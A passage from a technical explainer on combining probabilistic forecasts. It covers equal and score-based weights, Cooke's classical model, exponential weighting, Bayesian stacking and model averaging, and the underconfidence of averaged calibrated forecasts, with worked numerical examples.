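Fitting weights to 16 outcomes was not worthwhile when the forecasters' skill differed by 12 percent. When the difference was 30 percent, the equal-weight pool did worse than its best member.

Results on real data were less clear-cut. Krüger pooled survey-based and statistical forecasts of two US inflation measures, fitting the weights to the latest 16 quarters. Fitted weights scored better for the current quarter (1.10 against 1.19), while equal weights scored better a year ahead (1.70 against 1.76). Neither difference was statistically significant.

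Assuming equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights, Elliott and Liao found that averaging all the forecasts does worst when the optimal combination drops some and averages the rest. They therefore tried choosing the subset whose average had the lowest past error. In one simulation with eight forecasters and 100 past outcomes, the optimal combination used only two of the forecasters. The chosen subset had a mean squared error of 1.53, against 1.61 for least-squares weights and 1.74 for the average of all eight. When the optimal combination used seven of the eight, the full average was best, at 1.16 against 1.21 for the chosen subset.

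### Weights from past scores

A less demanding alternative to Bates and Granger's formula ignores the correlations and makes each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's past mean squared error. In the two-forecaster example, this gives the better forecast a weight of 1.44/2.44, or 0.59, and achieves about three quarters of the possible gain, with an error variance of 0.880.

The simpler weights are also easier to estimate. For normal errors, a large-sample approximation puts their standard error in this example at half that of the estimated optimal weight. The expected error variances are then roughly:

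| Past outcomes | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.915 |
| 50 | 0.910 | 0.885 | 0.888 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.883 | 0.880 |

The full formula outperforms the simpler one only after about 70 outcomes. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) also supports the common advice to ignore the covariances, based on simulations and a large-sample approximation.

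Ignoring correlations also avoids negative weights. If the correlation in the example were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the optimal weights would be 1.29 and −0.29. A negative weight may be acceptable for point forecasts, but in a pool of distributions it can produce negative probabilities. However, inverse-error weights don't account for duplicate forecasts. In Elliott and Liao's simulation with two useful forecasters out of eight, inverse-error weights did no better than equal weights.

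For probability forecasts, any positive proper score can replace the squared error. The resulting weights are often close to equal, because much of the score reflects uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. For example, average Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.22 give weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

Epidemiologists tried weights like these during the COVID-19 pandemic, with mixed results. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* found that score-weighted pools generally beat unweighted ones for one-week-ahead forecasts, though few past scores were available at first. *Chimeric forecasting* compared pools of computational models, human forecasters and both together. For deaths, performance weights improved the pool of models, made little difference to the mixed pool and made the human pool worse. For cases, they performed about the same as equal weights.

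### Cooke's classical model

Some experts have no forecasting record, and the correct answers to the questions they are asked may not be known for decades. In Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, the analyst creates a record by asking each expert seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The World Health Organization used this model to estimate the sources of foodborne disease, as *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes.

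Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the steps:

1. For every question, each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the percentiles are right, the answer has probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 of landing in the four intervals they create.
2. The analyst finds the fraction sₗ of the M seed answers that landed in each interval, and compares it with the expected fraction pₗ by computing 2M Σ sₗ ln(sₗ/pₗ). The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a value at least this large, according to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
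3. The information score measures how far the expert's distribution departs from a uniform one (or a log-uniform one, for quantities that span several orders of magnitude). On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2, and percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.
4. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Analysts often choose the cutoff that gives the pool itself the best combined score on the seed questions.

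Calibration usually dominates the weights, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, whereas information scores rarely differ by more than a few times. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The first gives wide ranges. One true answer falls below its range, one falls above, and the other eight split evenly around their medians. This expert has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, for a product of 0.46. The second expert gives narrower ranges. Three true answers fall below them, three fall above, and the other four split evenly around their medians. This expert's information score is higher, at 1.2, but the calibration score is only 0.002, so the product is also about 0.002. The first expert therefore gets more than 99 percent of the weight.

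Poor calibration is common among experts. Hanea and Nane report that 73 percent of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had a calibration score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies, and performance weights did better in 32. Hanea and Nane made a similar comparison for 63 studies with at least ten seed questions. The performance-weighted pool was clearly better calibrated in 51 percent of the studies and clearly worse in 8 percent, with no meaningful difference in the rest. It was also more informative in the vast majority of the studies.

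These comparisons are in-sample, meaning that the pool is tested on the same seed questions that set its weights. In 2008, Robert Clemen questioned whether the advantage would survive on new questions, though he had only a small set of studies. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”* reports that Eggstaff and colleagues later split the seed questions in 62 studies in every possible way, setting the weights on one part and testing them on the other. Hanea and Nane write that published out-of-sample tests confirm the in-sample results. Relying on even these tests requires assuming that skill on the seed questions carries over to the questions of interest, whose answers usually remain unknown.

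Another problem is noise in the calibration score. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give the same 5th and 95th percentiles for ten questions. One of them gives four medians that match the answers exactly. The method counts an exact match as falling below the median, so this expert's calibration score is 0.39 instead of 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against treating such a gap as a real difference in calibration. But the weights are proportional to the score, so the gap by itself cuts that expert's weight relative to the other's by more than half. They recommend at least 15 seed questions in most cases, up from the original eight to ten.

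Part of the method's apparent benefit may come from asking experts for distributions rather than from weighting the experts. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested point predictions using data on 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Taking the median of an equal-weight pool improved the predictions by 46 percent over averaging the experts' medians, and using performance weights improved them by 65 percent over the same baseline. Experts' point forecasts can include wild outliers, and *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulations to show that averages of such fat-tailed quantities may not converge. Probabilities of events can't produce such outliers because they stay between 0 and 1.

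### Exponential weighting

When outcomes arrive one at a time, the weights can change after each one. Exponential weighting starts each of K forecasters with a weight of 1/K. After every outcome, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by exp(−η × loss), using that forecaster's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The learning rate η determines how quickly the weights respond. Under the logarithmic score with η = 1, the multiplier is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

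The three rain forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 start with equal weights. If it rains, the new weights are 0.6/2.2, 0.7/2.2 and 0.9/2.2, or 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41. If it stays dry, they are 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. If it rains and the next day's forecasts are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pooled probability of rain is 0.31, compared with 0.33 under equal weights.

Raiffa derived the same update by conditioning the pool on new information. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) calls the method Bayesian model averaging and writes the weights as exponentials of summed log scores.

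The rule comes with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the weather or the forecasters. Let Pₖ be the product of the probabilities that forecaster k gave to the outcomes so far. Without rescaling, the forecaster's weight would be Pₖ/K. The pool's probability for each outcome equals the sum of these unscaled weights after the outcome divided by their sum before it. Multiplying the pool's probabilities over all rounds cancels the intermediate sums and leaves

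(P₁ + … + P_K)/K,

which is at least the largest Pₖ divided by K. Taking minus the logarithm gives

pool's total loss ≤ best forecaster's total loss + ln K.

For three forecasters, ln K is 1.10, so over 100 days the pool's average loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most 0.011. Even with 1,000 forecasters, the total excess is at most 6.9.

The guarantee does not promise calibration. In the 100-day rain record, one forecaster said 0.2 or 0.8 and was overconfident, while another could have said 0.5 every day and been perfectly calibrated. Their total losses, and those of two ways to pool them, are:

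| Forecast | Total logarithmic loss |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 69.3 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 63.9 |
| Exponential weighting of the two | 64.6 |
| Fixed weights of 1/3 and 2/3 | 61.1 |

By the end, exponential weighting has moved 99.6 percent of the weight to the overconfident forecaster, so its pooled probabilities are almost as extreme as that forecaster's. The fixed pool gives probabilities of 0.3 or 0.7, which match the observed frequencies exactly. The total loss of exponential weighting is guaranteed to stay within ln 2 of the better forecaster's, but not of the best mixture's.

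A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that happens loses all weight permanently. More generally, a long record makes the weights slow to respond when a different forecaster becomes the best. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* includes a version that uses only the latest 24 months of scores. This lets a forecaster recover, but the sums no longer cancel, so the ln K bound doesn't follow.

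### Choosing a scheme

With no record of past performance, equal weights are a sensible default, provided that near-duplicates share a single weight and forecasters known to be much worse are left out. If the forecasters share a prior and the analyst can model how their data are related, the analyst can sometimes derive weights from theory instead. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* does this for quadratic losses.

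A few dozen shared outcomes can be enough to justify inverse-error weights if the forecasters seem to differ in skill. In the two-forecaster example, these weights had the lowest expected error from about 10 to 70 outcomes. If the forecasters' past scores differ only slightly, equal weights are simpler and nearly as accurate.

Cooke's method suits one-off questions about quantities when the aim is a credible range and enough seed questions resemble the real ones. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weights often do well for central estimates, and claim that performance weights are better mainly for quantifying uncertainty.

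Exponential weighting makes sense for a steady stream of outcomes when the main risk is relying on the wrong forecaster. It is a poor choice if the forecasters have complementary strengths, because the weights tend to settle on one of them even when a mixture would do better. Finding that mixture requires scoring the pooled forecast itself, which takes a longer record.

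## Stacking: fitting the combination on held-out outcomes

Weighting by past scores evaluates each component separately, while stacking chooses the weights that would have given the pool the best score on outcomes not used to fit the components. A component with a poor average score can therefore get a large weight under stacking if it does well where the others do badly.

### From point predictions to distributions

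Wolpert proposed the idea for learning algorithms in *Stacked Generalization* (1992). His scheme trains each algorithm on part of the data and collects its predictions for the rest. A second algorithm takes those predictions as inputs and learns to correct their biases.

The second algorithm can be as simple as the weighted sum Breiman used in 1996. As Ting and Witten (1999) describe in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, his components were regression trees of different sizes or linear regressions with different numbers of variables. He fitted the weights by least squares and did not allow negative ones. Without that constraint, highly correlated components can get large weights of opposite sign. Weights of 9 and −8, for example, turn a difference of 0.1 °C between two forecasts into a correction of 0.8 °C to the first. Breiman reported that, with non-negative weights, the stacked prediction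 almost always had a lower error than the single component that did best in cross-validation (holding out each part of the data in turn), but he had no general proof.

Ting and Witten studied classification and got the best results when the second algorithm used the components' confidence, not just their predicted classes. Rain forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 predict the same class, but the second algorithm should treat them differently.

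In economics, Hall and Mitchell suggested in 2007 that forecasters pool whole densities, using the weights with the best logarithmic score on past outcomes. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, note that this is maximum likelihood estimation, because it picks the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. Geweke and Amisano developed the theory of these "optimal prediction pools" in 2011, but only for time series. According to Yao and colleagues, this was because refitting the models for every held-out observation took too much computation for other kinds of data.

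Yao and colleagues brought the two lines of work together by extending stacking from point predictions to the full predictive distributions of Bayesian models. Their method works with any proper scoring rule and approximates the held-out forecasts with little computation.

### The algorithm

With n outcomes, K components and the logarithmic score, stacking works as follows:

1. Hold out each outcome in turn, fit every component to the remaining data, and record the density pᵢₖ that component k gives to held-out outcome i.
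2. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that maximize (1/n) Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖpᵢₖ).
3. Refit every component to all n outcomes.
4. Use the weights from step 2 to pool the refitted components' forecasts of new outcomes.

Holding out a fifth of the data at a time requires only five fits per component in step 1. But the components then learn from 20 percent less data than in step 3, which can put those that need a lot of data at a disadvantage. Forecasts that people or models issued before the outcomes were known are already held out, so they don't need steps 1 and 3.

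Without step 1, stacking would favor overfitted models. For example, in a series of linear regressions where each adds one variable to the last, the largest regression could produce any weighted average of the regressions' predictions. Least squares already gives it the smallest possible squared error on its training data. Stacking by squared error on that data would therefore give the largest regression all the weight, even if the added variables were pure noise.

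Bayesian models have the same problem, although they average over many parameter values instead of choosing the best-fitting one. Suppose that two parameter values are equally plausible given all the data, and that they give one of the outcomes densities of 0.4 and 0.1. The model's in-sample density for that outcome is the mean, 0.25. But the data include that outcome, which made the second value less plausible. Without it, the second value would be four times as plausible as the first, and the density would be 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16. This is the harmonic mean of 0.4 and 0.1. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so a Bayesian model's log score is always at least as good in-sample as it would be with each outcome held out in turn, as Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) point out in *Locking and Quacking*. The gap is wider when the densities that plausible parameter values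 give the outcome differ more, as they often do in flexible models fitted to little data.

### Solving for the weights

Suppose two components, A and B, give these densities to three held-out outcomes:

| Outcome | A | B | Stacked pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.263 |
| Average log score (lower is better) | 1.474 | 1.609 | 1.378 |

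If A has weight w, stacking maximizes

ln(0.1 + 0.3w) + ln(0.4 − 0.3w) + ln(0.2 + 0.1w).

Setting the slope to zero gives 27w² + 18w − 22 = 0, so w is about 0.63.

Finding the best weights stays easy with many components because the total log score is a concave function of the weights. The pool's density at each outcome is linear in the weights, the logarithm of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Every local maximum is therefore a global maximum, so any method that keeps moving uphill ends at the best score. More than one set of weights may reach that score. If two components are identical, for instance, only their combined weight matters.

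One simple method starts from equal weights and repeatedly multiplies each weight by the component's average density ratio to the pool:

new wₖ = wₖ × (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢₖ/p̄ᵢ,

where p̄ᵢ is the pool's current density for outcome i. The new weights still sum to one, and the score never gets worse. In the example, the equal-weight pool gives every outcome a density of 0.25. A's ratios are 1.6, 0.4 and 1.2, which average 1.067, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.533. It then goes to 0.558 and 0.576, and reaches 0.63 after about a dozen steps.

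### Why Bayesian model averaging settles on one component

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the product of the densities that the model gave to each outcome, given the earlier ones. Exponential weighting uses the same product to set its weights.

Suppose the densities in the table are of this kind. Their product is 0.012 for A and 0.008 for B, so with equal priors A gets a posterior weight of 0.60, close to its stacking weight. If the three outcomes are repeated ten times, the ratio of the products grows from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and A's posterior weight rises to 0.98. Stacking still gives A a weight of 0.63, because repeating the data multiplies every sum of log densities by ten and so doesn't change which weight maximizes it. A pool with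 a weight of 0.98 on A has an average log score of 1.464, hardly better than A alone.

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models generated all the outcomes and computes the probability that each model is the one that did. The odds between two models grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, at a rate equal to the difference in their average log scores. Stacking is instead used to find the mixture that best predicts a new outcome. B gave one outcome in three a density four times as high as A's, and that remains a reason to keep B in the pool however long the pattern continues.

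If one of the models is true, Bayesian model averaging and stacking both correctly settle on it with enough data. When every model is wrong, their results differ, because Bayesian model averaging generally still converges on the model with the best expected log score, however small its lead. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that if future outcomes followed the Bayesian average, its weights would also be the best stacking weights.

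Bayesian model averaging is also sensitive to priors that barely affect the forecasts. Yao and colleagues consider a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1 and whose prior is normal with standard deviation 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 barely changes the estimate or the forecasts. But it spreads the prior probability ten times as thinly, which cuts the marginal likelihood, and therefore the model's posterior odds, by a factor of about ten. Stacking weights hardly change, because they depend only on the held-out forecasts.

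### How stacking performed

In the simplest experiment by Yao and colleagues, the outcomes were normal with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian model averaging put all its weight on the model with mean 3, whose expected log score is 0.080 worse than that of the true distribution. The best pool weights, about 0.62 on that model and 0.38 on the one with mean 4, reduce the shortfall to 0.011. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had a better log score than Bayesian model averaging at all but the smallest sample sizes. It did not recover the true distribution, since no mixture of the candidates equals a normal distribution centred on 3.4.

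They also fixed the sample at 15 outcomes and added more and more copies of the model with mean 4. Each copy had its own prior probability, so Bayesian model averaging shifted weight toward that model and its forecasts got worse. The stacked forecasts stayed the same apart from numerical noise.

In a second set of simulations, Yao and colleagues used regressions with 15 predictors that together explained 80 percent of the outcome's variance. They compared seven ways of choosing or combining models on samples of 5 to 200 observations, with 100 repetitions and 200 test outcomes each time. In one version, each of the 15 models used a single predictor, so all were wrong, and stacking seemed to do best even in small samples. In the other, model k used the first k predictors, so the largest model was correct. Most methods found it in large samples, but Bayesian model averaging didn't, because of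 its priors on the coefficients. Stacking was unstable when the sample was very small.

An alternative to stacking is to estimate the weights and the models' parameters together in a single mixture model. In a test with three candidate models and sample sizes of 4 to 50, this took about 30 times as long as stacking and gave worse forecasts, because the joint model was too complex for so little data.

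The largest real data set covered 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells had unsafe arsenic levels. Eight logistic regressions predicted whether a household would switch wells. Most of the stacking weight went to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, and very little went to the most complicated model. A plain logistic regression got a weight of 0.09, even though it was a special case of the leading model. That small weight helped because the leading model's distance curve bent implausibly at very short distances, and adding the plain regression partly straightened it.

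### Choosing the score

The choice of score can change the weights considerably. If the figures for A and B were probabilities given to the yes/no outcomes that occurred, stacking by the Brier score would give A a weight of 0.89, compared with 0.63 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score puts more weight on B because it penalizes A more heavily for the low probability of 0.10.

Yao and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score, partly because it is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the density at the outcome. Squared error on the forecast means is a poor substitute because it ignores the shape of the distribution. In the example with eight normal models, weights of 0.66 on the model with mean 1 and 0.34 on the model with mean 8 give a pooled mean close to the correct 3.4, but the pool has two peaks, neither near 3.4.

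The CRPS is a good alternative when the densities are unreliable or someone will judge the pool by its CRPS anyway. Allen and colleagues prove that, for any kernel score, finding the weights is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves quickly. The reason is visible in the formula for the pool's CRPS,

Σₖ wₖE|Xₖ − y| − ½ Σₖ Σₗ wₖwₗE|Xₖ − X′ₗ|,

where Xₖ and X′ₗ are independent draws from components k and l. The expectations don't involve the weights, so one can compute them once, by simulation if necessary. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, add that the CRPS often gives more robust estimates than the logarithmic score.

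Sometimes a forecast is used to make a decision that has its own costs. In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) pooled four models of daily sales for 28,903 product series from Walmart stores. They fitted the weights to 56 days and tested them on the next 28. Each unsold item cost 1 and each missed sale cost 9, so the simulated shop stocked up to the pool's 90 percent quantile. They scored the forecasts with a version of the CRPS for counts.

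| Weights | Forecast score | Inventory cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.186 | 93.94 |
| Fitted to the forecast score | 1.161 | 93.88 |
| Fitted to cost | 1.668 | 92.29 |
| Fitted to both | 1.134 | 92.37 |

Fitting the weights to cost alone lowered the cost by less than 2 percent and made the forecasts much worse, because cost depends on only one quantile of the forecast. To fit both cost and forecast quality, the program searched for weights where neither could be improved without worsening the other, then chose the set that came closest to the best value of each. The cost was nearly as low as when fitting to cost alone, and the forecasts were much better.

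It even beat the weights fitted to the forecast score alone, as measured by that score. A Poisson model, one of the four components, also beat them, with a score of 1.129. This suggests that 56 days of sales, most of them zero, were not enough to estimate each product's weights reliably.

### Approximating the held-out forecasts

Leaving out one outcome at a time in the Bangladesh study would have taken 3,020 fits for each of eight models, or 24,160 in all. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling needs only one fit per model.

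The method uses the harmonic mean from the earlier example. Fitting a Bayesian model typically produces a few thousand parameter values, drawn in proportion to their plausibility given all the data. The method removes the influence of outcome i by weighting each draw θ by 1/p(yᵢ|θ), the inverse of the density that θ gives to that outcome. The reweighted average of these densities is the held-out density.

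A draw under which the outcome was very improbable gets a huge weight, and a few such draws can dominate the average. The smoothing step fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 20 percent of the weights. It then replaces those weights with the values expected from the fitted curve and caps the largest.

Yao and colleagues also use the shape parameter of the fitted curve as a warning. If it exceeds 0.7 for an outcome, they refit the model without that outcome. In their simulations, the held-out scores predicted test scores poorly when the sample had fewer than five observations per parameter.

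### Splits that match the forecasting task

Leaving out single outcomes makes sense if the remaining data resemble what the forecaster will know when making the next forecast. In a time series they don't, because they include later outcomes. A model fitted to Monday's and Wednesday's temperatures can interpolate Tuesday's, which is much easier than forecasting it. Yao recommends scoring each outcome with a model fitted only to earlier ones. The forecasts being scored should also be made at the horizon of interest, since a model that is good one day ahead may be poor a month ahead.

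Related outcomes also need to be split with care. The split should leave out whole hospitals if the task is to forecast for a new hospital, but it can leave out single patients if the task is to forecast for the next patient at a known one. Forecasting questions that depend on the same event belong in the same fold, because a model trained on one question that reveals an election's winner has effectively been given the answers to the others.

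Related outcomes also make the record look longer than it is. In the example with A and B, ten copies of the same three outcomes would give the same weight, 0.63, as 30 independent outcomes, but they would provide no more evidence about that weight than the original three.

Even a correct split can't help if a component changes after the weights are fitted. Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, stacked several models of the British epidemic while the modellers were still revising them. One model of deaths in South East England became the best available on May 1, but the combination methods didn't weight it heavily until May 11. Equal weights could do better than fitted ones when a good new model had no track record, but fitted weights did better on average. For hospital bed occupancy,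 the average interval score, which penalizes wide intervals and outcomes outside them, was 488 for fixed stacking weights, 514 for time-varying ones and 541 for equal ones.

### What a weight means, and letting it vary

Yao describes a component's stacking weight as roughly the probability that the component will give the next outcome a higher density than any other component does. The weight is not the probability that the component is true or a measure of its overall accuracy. The approximation requires the highest density to be well above the others for most outcomes. In the example, A gave the highest density to two of the three outcomes and had a weight of 0.63.

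The component with the largest weight may therefore be a bad choice on its own. Suppose one component gives 90 percent of outcomes a density of 0.3 and the rest a density of 0.0001, while another gives every outcome 0.2. The first has the worse average log score, 2.00 against 1.61, because of the outcomes to which it gives 0.0001. Stacking still gives it a weight of 0.70, since the second component gives those outcomes a reasonable density. A component with a small weight may be the only one that gives some rare kind of outcome a reasonable density, so Yao advises against dropping it.

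Fixed weights don't use any advance knowledge of when a component will do well. For example, one weather model may be better in summer and another in winter. Fitting separate weights for each season would use this difference, but each fit would have less data. If the data were split into many small groups, the weights would be mostly noise.

Hierarchical stacking is a compromise between ordinary stacking and a separate fit for each group. It gives each component a number in each group, then exponentiates the numbers and rescales them to get weights that sum to one within each group. A prior pulls each component's numbers toward a common value, and the method learns the strength of that pull from the data. The result is close to ordinary stacking when the groups look alike, and close to separate fits when they clearly differ and have enough data. Extensions let the weights change smoothly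 with a continuous input or with time, as in an application to election polls that Yao mentions.

### Small samples

Stacking can be very unstable when there are few outcomes. In the example with A and B, leaving out the first outcome changes A's weight from 0.63 to 0. Leaving out the second changes it to 1, and leaving out the third changes it to 0.5.

For independent outcomes like these, a large-sample approximation puts the standard error of A's weight at 0.18 with 30 outcomes and still 0.06 with 300. If all K components belong in the pool, estimating their weights from n outcomes worsens the expected log score by about (K − 1)/(2n) per outcome. Equal weights score only 0.009 per outcome worse than the best weights here, so stacking should beat them on average only when it is fitted on more than about 60 outcomes.

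One remedy is to treat the weights as uncertain and give them a prior. Wadsworth and Niemi define a probability distribution over the possible weights, proportional to

prior × exp(−η × total CRPS of the pool),

and use its mean as the weights. The constant η sets how strongly the data count against the prior. Unlike ordinary stacking, this also gives a range for each weight.

They tested the method on 3,000 simulated epidemics with four forecasting models. A weak prior worked less well than it had in their simpler simulations. A strong prior centred on equal weights gave the best average scores in most weeks, but worse calibration than the weak prior. Its PIT histogram was less flat and looked much like that of the equal-weight pool.

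Wadsworth and Niemi also pooled one-week-ahead forecasts of flu hospitalizations from the 2023–24 FluSight competition, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs. Their method, which used a weak prior and gave recent weeks slightly more influence, had the best average CRPS of the four methods compared in 31 of 53 locations and the worst in three. Bayesian model averaging was best in 17, while equal weights were best in none and worst in 36. The comparison included only teams that submitted a forecast every week, so it avoided the missing forecasts that complicate fitting in practice.

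Another approach makes fuller use of the data. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, fits the weights to in-sample forecasts but corrects for overfitting. For each component, he estimates how much its total log score worsens between the training data and held-out data, and calls this its optimism. Components with more optimism get smaller starting weights vₖ, proportional to exp(−optimism). The final weights minimize

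Σₖ wₖ ln(wₖ/vₖ) − Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖqᵢₖ),

where qᵢₖ is component k's in-sample density for outcome i. The first term keeps the weights close to their starting values. The second grows with the number of outcomes and eventually dominates.

Vassend compared this with stacking and with exponential weights based on held-out log scores, using six machine-learning models on 12 data sets with yes/no outcomes. The average log scores on test data included:

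| Data set (observations) | Vassend's method | Stacking | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer (65) | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility (99) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| German credit (999) | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| Income (30,161) | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

Stacking did worse than both alternatives on the two smallest data sets. By about 1,000 observations it did nearly as well as Vassend's method, and on the largest set it did better. Exponential weights fell behind as the data grew, for the same reason as Bayesian model averaging. More flexible combining rules can do much worse than stacking in small samples. On the cervical cancer data, a logistic regression on the six forecasts scored 0.705, slightly worse than always forecasting 0.5.

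### What the optimum guarantees

At the optimum, the density ratios used to solve for the weights average exactly one for every component with positive weight and at most one for the others. Suppose every weight, including component k's, shrinks by a small fraction ε and component k receives the freed weight. The average log density then changes by about ε times k's average ratio to the pool minus one, that is, by about ε(average ratio − 1). No such shift can raise the average log density at the optimum, so no component's average ratio is above one. The weighted average of the ratios is always exactly one, because the pool is the weighted average of the components, so no component with positive weight can have an average ratio below one. In the example, A's ratios are 1.386, 0.473 and 1.141, B's are 0.346, 1.893 and 0.761, and both sets average one.

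Calibration requires much more than stacking does. Suppose outcomes follow the pool's density p̄ whenever it is the forecast. Then, for every fixed density q that is positive only where p̄ is, the expected ratio q(Y)/p̄(Y) is the integral of (q/p̄) × p̄, which is one. Stacking imposes this equation only for the K component densities, and only on average over all occasions. With a single component, the pool is that component, so the ratio is always one, however badly calibrated the forecasts are.

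The optimality condition can hold whether or not the pool is calibrated, as the 100-day rain record shows. Suppose a second forecaster said 0.1 whenever the first, overconfident forecaster said 0.2, and 0.9 whenever the first said 0.8. Stacking gives the first forecaster all the weight, the second has an average ratio of 0.94, and the pool is as overconfident as the first forecaster. If the second forecaster had instead said 0.5 every day, stacking would have given the first a weight of 2/3, and the pool would have been perfectly calibrated.

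## Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

In the 100-day rain record, averaging helped because one forecaster was overconfident and the other was cautious. When every forecaster is already calibrated, the averaged forecast still scores better than the forecasters' mean score, but its probabilities no longer match how often the events happen.

### Two calibrated rain forecasters

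*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) describes two experts who forecast rain over three equal blocks of days. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's numbers.

| Forecast | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Brier score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Expert 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Equal-weight pool | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.204 | 0.241 |
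| True frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

Both experts are calibrated. Expert 1 forecasts a 1/3 chance of rain in blocks 1 and 2, where it rains on (2/3 + 0)/2 = 1/3 of the days, and a 2/3 chance in block 3, where it rains on 2/3 of the days. The same reasoning applies to expert 2, with blocks 1 and 3 swapped.

The pool is not calibrated. It rains on 2/3 of the days when the pooled probability is 1/2, and on none of the days when that probability is 1/3. Both probabilities are too close to the overall frequency of rain, 4/9.

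The pool's Brier score is 1/4 on every day in the outer blocks and 1/9 in the middle one, for an average of 0.204. Its entropy, the score we would expect if its probabilities were calibrated, averages 0.241, so the pool scores 0.037 better than its probabilities imply. The disagreement D is (1/3)²/4 = 1/36 in the outer blocks and zero in the middle one, for an average of 0.0185, and the gap of 0.037 is exactly twice this average.

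Murphy's decomposition shows that the pool separates the blocks well but assigns them the wrong probabilities. Its resolution is 0.099, four times that of either expert and as high as that of the true frequencies, because its two values separate the wet blocks from the dry one perfectly. But its reliability penalty is 0.056, while the experts' is zero. Replacing the forecasts of 1/2 with 2/3 and those of 1/3 with 0 would lower the score to 0.148.

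Miscalibrated probabilities can lead to worse decisions. Guo and colleagues consider someone who should prepare for rain exactly when its probability exceeds 1/2. The pooled probability never exceeds 1/2, so if this person relies on it, they never prepare and choose correctly on only 5/9 of the days. Following either expert alone gives the right choice on 2/3 of the days, even though both experts have worse Brier scores than the pool. Knowing the true frequencies raises this to 7/9. When the pooled probability is exactly 1/2, the two choices look equally good, but a user of the pool would also never prepare with any threshold between 1/2 and 2/3.

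### A proof for yes/no events

The blocks are not a special case. Let p₁ and p₂ be two calibrated forecasts of an event with outcome Y.

1. On the occasions when a calibrated forecast equals p, the average of Y is p, so the average of Yp is p². Averaging over all occasions gives E[Yp₁] = E[p₁²] and E[Yp₂] = E[p₂²].
2. Suppose that the pool p̄ = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂ is calibrated too. Then E[Yp̄] = E[p̄²].
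3. By step 1, the left side is wE[p₁²] + (1 − w)E[p₂²]. Subtracting E[p̄²] from it leaves w(1 − w)E[(p₁ − p₂)²], which must therefore be zero.

When w is strictly between 0 and 1, this is possible only if the two forecasts are always equal to each other. With more than two components, the quantity left over in step 3 is E[D], the expected disagreement.

The same algebra gives the direction of the error. Without the assumption in step 2, it shows that

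E[(Y − p̄)p̄] = E[D].

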